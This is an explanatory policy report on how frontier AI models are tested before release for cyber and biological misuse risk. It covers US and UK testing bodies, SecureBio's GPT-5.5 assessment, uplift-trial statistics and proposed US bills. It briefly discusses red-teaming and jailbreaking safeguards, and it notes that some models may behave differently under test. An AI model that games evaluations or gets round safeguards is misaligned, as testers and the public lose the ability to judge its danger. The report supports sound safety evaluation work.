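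Accounts of the framework differ on how broadly it applies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says it applies to models with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports a definition that refers to state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which could include biological risks. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the framework's text.

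### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework on time, at the start of August. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but did not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with those companies, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

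The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, which is a clear reason to keep the tests secret. That reason applies less clearly to the rules for taking part. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

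People who had seen or heard about the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps. Excluding open models matters a great deal for terrorism because no provider can monitor or recall a downloaded copy. The order itself does not make this distinction, so the framework's drafters seem to have added it. A practical reason may be that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to show them to the NSA before release. American testers can still examine these models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but by then they can only warn people about a bad result.

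Other basic questions remained open after the framework was complete. In August, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. SecureWorld had noted in May that nobody had defined how a new review process would fit with CAISI's agreements. In September, people familiar with the process told Axios that they did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review the models, or exactly which models counted. One person quoted in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) said the definition amounted to little more than trusting companies to recognize when they were making a new frontier model.

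The NSA has taken a leading role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies that had joined the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the industry it covers. Critics object to this secrecy and to giving the job to an agency that also hacks computers to gather intelligence.

The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished at the beginning of November, three months after officials finished it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records a few days later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who saw the records,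 judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration then refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What the Super Intelligence Force does about testing

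In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on what they call super intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

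The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the published accounts of the meeting mention no new testing requirement. The members decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and the control of models. Because it includes biosecurity, the report could lead officials to reconsider the gap left by a cyber-only threshold.

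The task force's most concrete project is a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is in charge of building it. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan mentions no penalty.

Such reports would complement testing before release, which estimates whether safeguards will hold, by showing when they have failed in use. If a terrorist group found a way past a model's biology safeguards, an early report could let officials alert other developers whose models might have the same weakness. The reports would cover only failures that a company notices, so they would miss anyone using downloaded weights in private. In September, the White House framework had no public standard for reporting incidents,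 according to Axios, whereas European Union law already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

Two other plans could affect who does the testing. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, national security agencies had until October to start a programme with AI companies to share threat intelligence and red-team models together. Klare (2026) argues in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later are signs of a more cautious administration. The many overlapping bodies suggest that the administration has not yet decided which should be responsible.

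### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government announced its institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, like its American counterpart. Ministers changed the name in February 2025 to emphasise serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The institute is a research and testing body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, and it began with no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Developers give it access by agreement, so each company can decide how much to show. OpenAI let the institute test two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, while Anthropic gave it what the company called a brief initial window to attack the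 safeguards on Fable 5.

The UK institute's influence comes largely from its technical skill, for example in building cyber ranges. It has also worked directly with its US counterpart. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests included assessments of the model's biological and cyber abilities.

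| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements with five named companies | Executive order, with voluntary participation | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological and chemical |
| Timing of access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Varies by agreement |
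| Power to block a release | None | None | None at its creation |
| What the public can see | Some reports, until the reported pause in June 2026 | The order and some released records | Detailed results for selected models |

The institute publishes far more than its American counterparts now do, so some of the best public evidence about what American models could do for an attacker comes from a British government body. But its results sometimes come too late to inform debate about a model's release. It published its detailed results on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

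### An early warning about cryptography

Voluntary cooperation produced its most striking result so far in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments private and lets computers verify each other's identity, so a practical way of breaking it could let criminals or terrorists do a lot of damage.

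Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public. They disclosed the weaknesses on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

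Governments were able to act before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. American officials also briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Defenders thus learned which way to move without potential attackers learning much they could use.

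The companies' own staff found these weaknesses before any release, so the case is better evidence for early reporting than for government testing. A test in the last month before launch might have found them much later, or missed them if nobody had thought to look.

It was also a relatively easy case for cooperation, because Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and neither had to give up a product to report what it had found. A company would face a harder choice if testers found, a week before an expensive launch, that its model gave substantial help to people trying to make a biological weapon. Under the American arrangements, it could release the model despite the warning, unless the government found another law to stop it.

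## How a security test gets from a threat model to a verdict

A security test begins with a concern about a type of attacker and ends with a judgement about one model. Government institutes, developers and outside testers follow roughly the same eight steps, though they often merge or skip some. The nonprofit SecureBio followed most of them in assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its published account shows where the difficulties are. SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026.

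| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What testers have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose an attacker and a harm | Past cases, intelligence, expert opinion | A threat model | Which attackers are plausible enough to matter |
| 2. Pick safe stand-in tasks | The chain of tasks in the threat model | Exercises that need similar skills | Whether success at the exercise predicts success at the real thing |
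| 3. Obtain the model | The developer's cooperation | Versions with and without safeguards | Whether these versions match the one the public will get |
| 4. Elicit its best performance | Tools, instructions, repeated attempts | The highest scores the testers could reach | Whether a real attacker could do better |
| 5. Compare with a baseline | Results from people without the model | An estimate of uplift | What the attacker would use instead |
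| 6. Test the safeguards | A red team, or a set of harmful and harmless requests | A record of what got through | How hard a real attacker would try |
| 7. Set the result against a threshold | All the results so far | A verdict | How sure they need to be |
| 8. Report | The verdict and the evidence | A public or confidential document | Which details would help an attacker |

### Choosing an attacker and safe tasks

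Many companies describe the attacker too vaguely for anyone to design a test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. The company Magic described a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "well-resourced" or low-skilled attackers without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. Zhang wants testers to state six things in advance: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

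Amazon ran a similar test for an attacker without expert training. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, either with an unreleased model or with only the internet. Participants in the biological part needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Such limits make recruitment slow, and the researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get just over 2,000 registrations. The limits also mean that the results apply to people with a little training and don't show how much the model would help a qualified scientist.

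Testers can't have people make a weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they need substitutes. SecureBio's main set of virology questions covers methods with both good and bad uses but leaves out openly hazardous material. Participants in Amazon's test planned attacks on paper, and experts estimated whether the plans would have worked. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study did real laboratory work, but on harmless tasks. Each substitute requires a different judgement. A grader has to imagine how a written plan would turn out, while someone reading the laboratory results has to assume that the harmless work was about as hard as the harmful kind.

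### Four kinds of evidence

Stand-in tasks produce four main kinds of evidence. The cost figures below for question sets and human trials come from a METR researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Kind of evidence | Cost | Time | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build two leading ones, and little to reuse them | Days, once the questions exist | Whether the model knows as much as experts | A user may be unable to apply the answers |
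| Agent tasks | Months of work to build a hard one, then as little as $168 a run in the UK's cyber tests | Hours or days for each run | What the model can do by itself | They leave out what a person would add |
| Expert red-teaming | Mainly specialists' time | Days or weeks | Unexpected abilities, poor reasoning, weak refusals | The result depends on a few people's skill and opinions |
| Human trials | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial | Weeks to run, and much longer to prepare | How much better people do with the model | They are slow and can miss moderate effects |

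SecureBio collected the first three kinds during its week with GPT-5.5. The newer version scored 52.0% on 322 questions about practical virology, higher than any expert who had taken the test. It also beat the experts on three other question sets, except for one person who had answered only two questions. SecureBio calculated the virology score's margin of ±0.3 percentage points from at least ten runs of the same test, so the margin doesn't measure how well the questions represent the work a weapon would require.

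Question sets were more useful when models did badly on them, because testers could argue that a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the researcher at METR argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. A high score is a reason to investigate further, but testers can't determine from it how dangerous the model is.

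The results on the agent tasks were less certain. GPT-5.5 performed strongly on both of SecureBio's sets but did not beat the best existing models, and it refused so often on the second set that few runs were left to analyse.

For the third kind of evidence, three scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience talked with the two versions for about 22 hours. They noticed things that a fixed set of questions would probably have missed. When one of them described some samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until the expert pointed it out. Testers can learn a lot from these observations about how the model might help a specialist, but three other scientists might have asked different questions and formed a different impression.

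SecureBio did not run a human trial, so its assessment compares the model with experts and does not measure how much more a particular person could do with the model's help.

### Getting the model's best performance

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally screen biological requests, but GPT-5.5 still had its trained refusals. Its scores therefore reflected both its capability and its refusals. Refusals had a small effect on the question sets, where the model refused at most 4.9% of the questions, and a large effect on some of the agent tasks.

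Testers can count a refusal as a failure, which understates the model's ability, or leave it out, which can distort comparisons. On one question set, the older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then completed part of the task, which made refusals harder to count. Testing a version trained without refusals would avoid most of these problems, which is why CAISI's access to models with reduced safeguards matters.

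The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. Zhang asks whether testers should count a success within five attempts or within 100. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The right number depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a network can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so 100 attempts may be realistic. A novice in a laboratory might need weeks to try each answer and might not recognise the right one.

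In a human trial, the result depends partly on how skilled the participants are at using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in which most people thought that participants in safety trials should have some training with AI or already know how to use it. Many had seen participants use the model less than researchers expected, and some warned of people relying on it too much. More practice would bring a trial closer to what a determined attacker could manage, but even good training becomes dated, because outside developers may take months to build tools that get more out of a model. Some models may also behave differently under test, so testers can seldom be sure that they have found the upper limit of what a model can do.

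### Comparing people with and without the model

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers should focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more on whether it increases the harm its users can do. The Amazon study shows that these questions can have different answers. Experts judged that the model gave instruction of at least expert quality in 69% of the chemical cases they rated. But people with the model did not write chemical plans that were enough better than those of people with the internet to meet Amazon's test for uplift. Of the four kinds of weapon, only radiological weapons met it.

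Gupta and colleagues got this result by dividing the participants for each kind of weapon into three groups. One group worked without the model, one worked with it, and one wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people start a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed, and another expert stepped in when their scores were far apart.

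Choosing a baseline is becoming harder. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, because otherwise their internet-only group would have used AI too. But a real attacker in 2026 can use those summaries and last year's open-weight models. Testers can compare a new model with the internet as it was before chatbots to measure how much AI as a whole adds, or with today's free tools to measure only the new model's marginal risk.

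### How many people a trial needs

Weapons work is hard, so few novices succeed even at the stand-in tasks, and a trial needs many participants to tell a real effect from luck. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the people without AI finished the core work. Suppose a new trial has to detect whether a model doubles that rate to 13.2%. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

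- n is the number of people in each group.
- p₁ is the success rate without the model, here 0.066.
- p₂ is the success rate with the model that the trial should be able to detect, here 0.132.
- z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the model makes no difference. The test is two-sided, which means that it looks for harm to performance as well as improvement.
- z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.

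The first part is 2.80² = 7.84. The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the two success rates, and is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762. The squared difference between the rates is 0.066² = 0.004356. So n = 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or about 317 people in each group. A slightly different version of the formula, in *Statistical primer*, gives about 320.

The trial would need about 634 people, while the largest public laboratory trial had 153, or about 77 in each group. If the cost rose in proportion, it would be nearly $8 million instead of $1.9 million. Smaller effects take many more people to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 9.9%, which is still an increase of half, a trial would need about 1,086 people in each group.

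Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity specialists, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues report their forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it. So few people succeeded that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

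Researchers can learn more from a small trial by measuring how far each person progressed, or by having the same person work both with and without the model. They can also observe how participants work. The pilot at Los Alamos was too small for a firm statistical result, but Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that watching people use AI in a laboratory is useful for more than testing a hypothesis.

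*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a new analysis of Hong and colleagues' trial, supports them. It draws on participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had gone on to use a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21% as the original count implied. Many people had failed because of a choice they made at a computer, which a better model could have corrected.

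### Eight weeks of work in a 30-day window

The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, but the White House order allows the government only up to 30 days with a model before its release to partners. Even if all 153 participants had been ready to start on the first day, the trial would have been little more than half finished when the 30 days ended. Preparation took far longer, since four people worked on the project for over a year. According to the researcher at METR, companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

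The cyber tests that the order asks for are much quicker. If officials used the same period to test for biological danger, or if a law copied it, they would have to rely on the faster kinds of evidence, as SecureBio did when it had eight days.

Testers could start earlier, on versions of the model that are still in training. A trial that began three months before the planned release would have time to finish. But later training can add abilities, so testers would have to repeat the quick tests on the final version and decide whether the trial's result still held. The developer would also have to hand over a valuable, unfinished model months before it could sell it.

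The METR researcher proposes running a thorough trial about every six months, alongside quick tests of every new model, to help interpret the quick tests' results. For example, if people in a trial gained little from a model that scored 50% on a set of questions, a new model with the same score would cause less concern. The researcher considers the shortage of people who can organise such trials a bigger obstacle than cost, because companies could share the cost and one trial can include several models.

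However, a trial on last year's models can understate the risk from this year's. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held back novices in 2025, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Testers might partly update the result by putting the novices' recorded questions to each new model, which would take days and require no new participants. They would learn whether the advice had improved, but not whether a novice would carry it out properly.

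The proposal also depends on the developer being able to respond to dangers found after release. If a trial finds a danger three months after a hosted model comes out, the company can tighten its safeguards, and the METR researcher thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. With an open-weight model, the same finding would come too late to be of much use.

Shorter trials are another possibility. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program used in AI research and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This design is quick partly because it measures every participant's progress, whereas most people in the laboratory trial failed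 the main test. A similar exercise in biology could compare a new model with one that researchers had already studied in a long trial. It would suit computer work better than laboratory work, because AI does not make cells grow faster.

### Testing whether the safeguards hold

SecureBio tested safeguards less extensively than capabilities. It gave GPT-5.5 542 requests, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful requests than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4's result included the effect of its separate filters, and OpenAI had switched such filters off for the GPT-5.5 assessment, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released product would refuse harmful requests. Testers need the whole product, as customers will use it, to test its safeguards.

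SecureBio also made no systematic attempt to defeat the safeguards. If it had tried and failed, the safeguards could still have been vulnerable. If a red team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate all 100 attempts would fail about one time in 20. An attacker who also made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, and a provider may close the account long before the hundredth attempt. Testers therefore need to know how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed.

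### From a result to a verdict

A threshold is most useful when testers fix it before they see the results. Amazon's safety policy uses the term "material uplift", which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised because the policy put no number on it. Gupta and colleagues later supplied one. Access to the model had to raise at least one of the graders' scores by at least 10% of the scale, and the increase had to be unlikely to be due to chance. Both conditions had to hold when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. The 10% is still a matter of judgement, but because it is stated, others can dispute it.

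When the radiological results exceeded the threshold, Amazon retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is how the process should work, but passing the same kind of test after retraining is weaker evidence than passing it the first time, because Amazon had trained the model specifically to fix what the test had found.

The American cyber threshold, by contrast, is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

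A test can go wrong by flagging a harmless model or by passing a dangerous one. False alarms become more likely as testers make more comparisons. If a model gives no help and testers make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Amazon corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. This makes a real effect easier to miss, especially with only about 45 people in most of its groups.

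An example with invented numbers shows how much a trial's size matters. If 20 of 200 models give dangerous help, a trial with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate would catch 16 of them and miss four. It would also flag nine of the 180 harmless models. A smaller trial with 36% power would catch only about seven of the dangerous models and miss 13. It would still raise nine false alarms, so most of the models it flagged would be harmless.

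A false alarm may delay a useful product or keep it from researchers who need it. A missed danger is harder to correct once a model's weights are public, so a cautious tester might accept more false alarms before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

Often the evidence supports neither a pass nor a failure. On the main measure in Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that the models did not triple the success rate, but it does not rule out a doubling. The verdict therefore depends on which of these is the threshold for concern, which is another reason to set the threshold before the test.

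More testing won't always remove the doubt. One convincing demonstration can show that a model is dangerous, but testers would have to cover every plausible attacker, tool and route to harm to show that it is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company warned that its current methods might soon be unable to clearly rule out its next threshold.

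SecureBio's verdict on GPT-5.5 was of this kind. SecureBio was unsure whether the safeguards would hold, and concluded only that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern. OpenAI could reasonably read that as a reason for strong safeguards, but it was not a recommendation to release the model or hold it back.

### What the report has to contain

To weigh such a verdict, readers need to know which version of the model the testers had, which safeguards were on, how they counted refusals, who was in the human comparison group and how much time everyone had. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found that no developer's model report met all of it.

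Testers also have to leave some details out of their reports, because a full account of a dangerous answer could help an attacker as much as the model would. SecureBio published its scores, refusal rates and dates of access. When it quoted the model on a sensitive task, it replaced the task's goal and the correct answers with general descriptions in brackets, so that readers could see how the refusal had failed without learning the sensitive information.

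## What a law requiring tests would have to settle

SecureBio could warn OpenAI about GPT-5.5, but OpenAI was free to decide how to respond. A law could attach consequences to such a warning. No federal law in the United States yet requires anyone to evaluate an AI model's risks before release, according to the summary of the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026. Legislators who want such a law have to choose which models it covers, when developers must submit them, what testers may see and what result stops a release. They also have to choose who decides, how a developer can appeal and what the penalties are.

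### The main proposals

Two older bills are the simplest. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would assign testing to the Energy Department.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as bipartisan. The draft would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Obernolte introduced the much more detailed *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted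 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Two more bills appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act.

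Outsiders have also written proposals. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, borrows its methods from the regulation of nuclear materials and dangerous germs.

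In the table, a dash means that the published summary of a proposal does not cover the point.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests, and when | What could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Over 10^26 training operations, and either general-purpose or built for weapons-related or cyber work | The developer, using a government test; officials may then review the results for up to 90 days | Officials find that safeguards against weapons or cyber risks are insufficient | Dead |
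| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | The developer does not take part | In committee |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | — | Existing federal programmes | — | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private bodies, at least every six months | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; Trahan has revised it |
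| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | The government judges the model unsafe | No known bill |
| Anthropic's reported draft, October 2026 | Frontier models | Registered private evaluators, periodically | A judge agrees that the model threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Company proposal |
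| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November 2026 | The most advanced models, sorted by hazard | Federal examiners inside companies, as models are built | No explicit power to block | Unsigned proposal |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | The commerce secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
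| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Private verification bodies, before release | The developer has no approval | Introduced |
| AI Threat Prevention Act, December 2026 | — | Independent testers, before use or deployment | A ban on the most dangerous systems | Nonprofit's proposal |

### Which models the law covers

Training compute is the number of calculations that computers perform to train a model. The 2024 bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER Act all use the same cut-off, 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros. The main attraction of this measure is that a developer can work it out before training starts. A common approximation is:

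operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the cut-off. If the developer then used another 20% of that amount to refine the model, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26, just over it. The FRONTIER Act counts this later training towards the total. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no rule on this, so a developer near the cut-off could argue that later training doesn't count.

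A more serious problem is that strong models can fall below the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. None of these models would have met the definitions in the three bills, however well they performed on tests of hacking or biology. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, so officials would need the companies' own figures to apply the rule correctly.

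According to Kaplan, better training methods have improved models more than extra computing power has in recent years. A fixed computing cut-off therefore lets more dangerous models through each year. If developers needed half as much computing power every year to reach the same ability, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. The law would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as capable.

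Lowering the cut-off could deal with this, but none of the three bills lets officials do it alone. Under the FRONTIER Act they could only raise it, even though the act requires them to take more efficient training into account when they set it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the 2024 bill, the commerce secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. These limits protect small developers from a regulator that wants to extend its reach, but they also mean the law can cover more models only when Congress acts.

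A law could instead cover models according to what they can do, as Executive Order 14409 does for cyber ability. This fits the concern about terrorists best, because attackers don't care how much computing went into a model. But nobody knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until it is tested. Legislators could get round this by requiring a quick test for every model above a low compute cut-off, and a full examination for those whose results warrant it. Quick tests take only days once the questions exist, so including some harmless models would add little work.

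The unsigned November framework takes the capability approach further. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The government already defines hazard levels for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which is little time to agree on how much help with a weapon is unacceptable.

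The third option is company size, which the FRONTIER Act adds to the compute cut-off and measures over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification body, so the heaviest costs would fall on companies that could afford them.

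However, a developer's size is a poor guide to the danger its models pose. A well-funded start-up could spend $3 billion on a model and publish the weights for free, which is the form of release that gives terrorists the easiest access. If it earned almost nothing, it would not count as a large developer, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. It would still have to publish a report on the model and could receive an emergency order, but it would not need an outside audit.

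Specialised models raise a similar difficulty. The 2024 bill mentions models designed for biology or chemistry but covers them only if they also exceed 10^26 operations, so a much smaller model trained on biological data would be exempt. Legislators could set a lower cut-off for these models, since officials can infer little about them from the general one.

### When a developer must submit the model

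The 2024 bill defined "deploy" as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, and expressly included open-source release. That definition would have required a developer to run the government's test before sharing a covered model with selected partners, the way Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview. It would not have covered use by the developer's own staff.

The bill gave officials up to 90 days to review the results, three times the maximum in Executive Order 14409. An eight-week laboratory trial would fit within that time with about a month to spare, provided that the participants were ready at the start. The bill barred the release of a model that officials had prohibited, but it did not clearly require a developer to wait during a review. The commerce secretary could have closed this gap with regulations on timing. Without them, a developer could have submitted its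 results and published the weights the next day.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the duty to take part begins much earlier, because anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run counts as a developer. The Energy Department could therefore ask for information while the model was still in training. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, and a developer that had joined the programme and handed over everything the department requested could release its model before the testers reached a conclusion.

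The FRONTIER Act would mainly schedule assessments by date. Verification bodies would report at least every six months, so a company could release several models between reports. Officials could order an extra assessment if the risk changed significantly. Developers would publish their own risk assessment of each new model before or at release, so outsiders might not see it until the model was available. The act also treats publishing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" that requires a new report. This rule is useful because users with the weights could remove the safeguards on which the earlier report relied.

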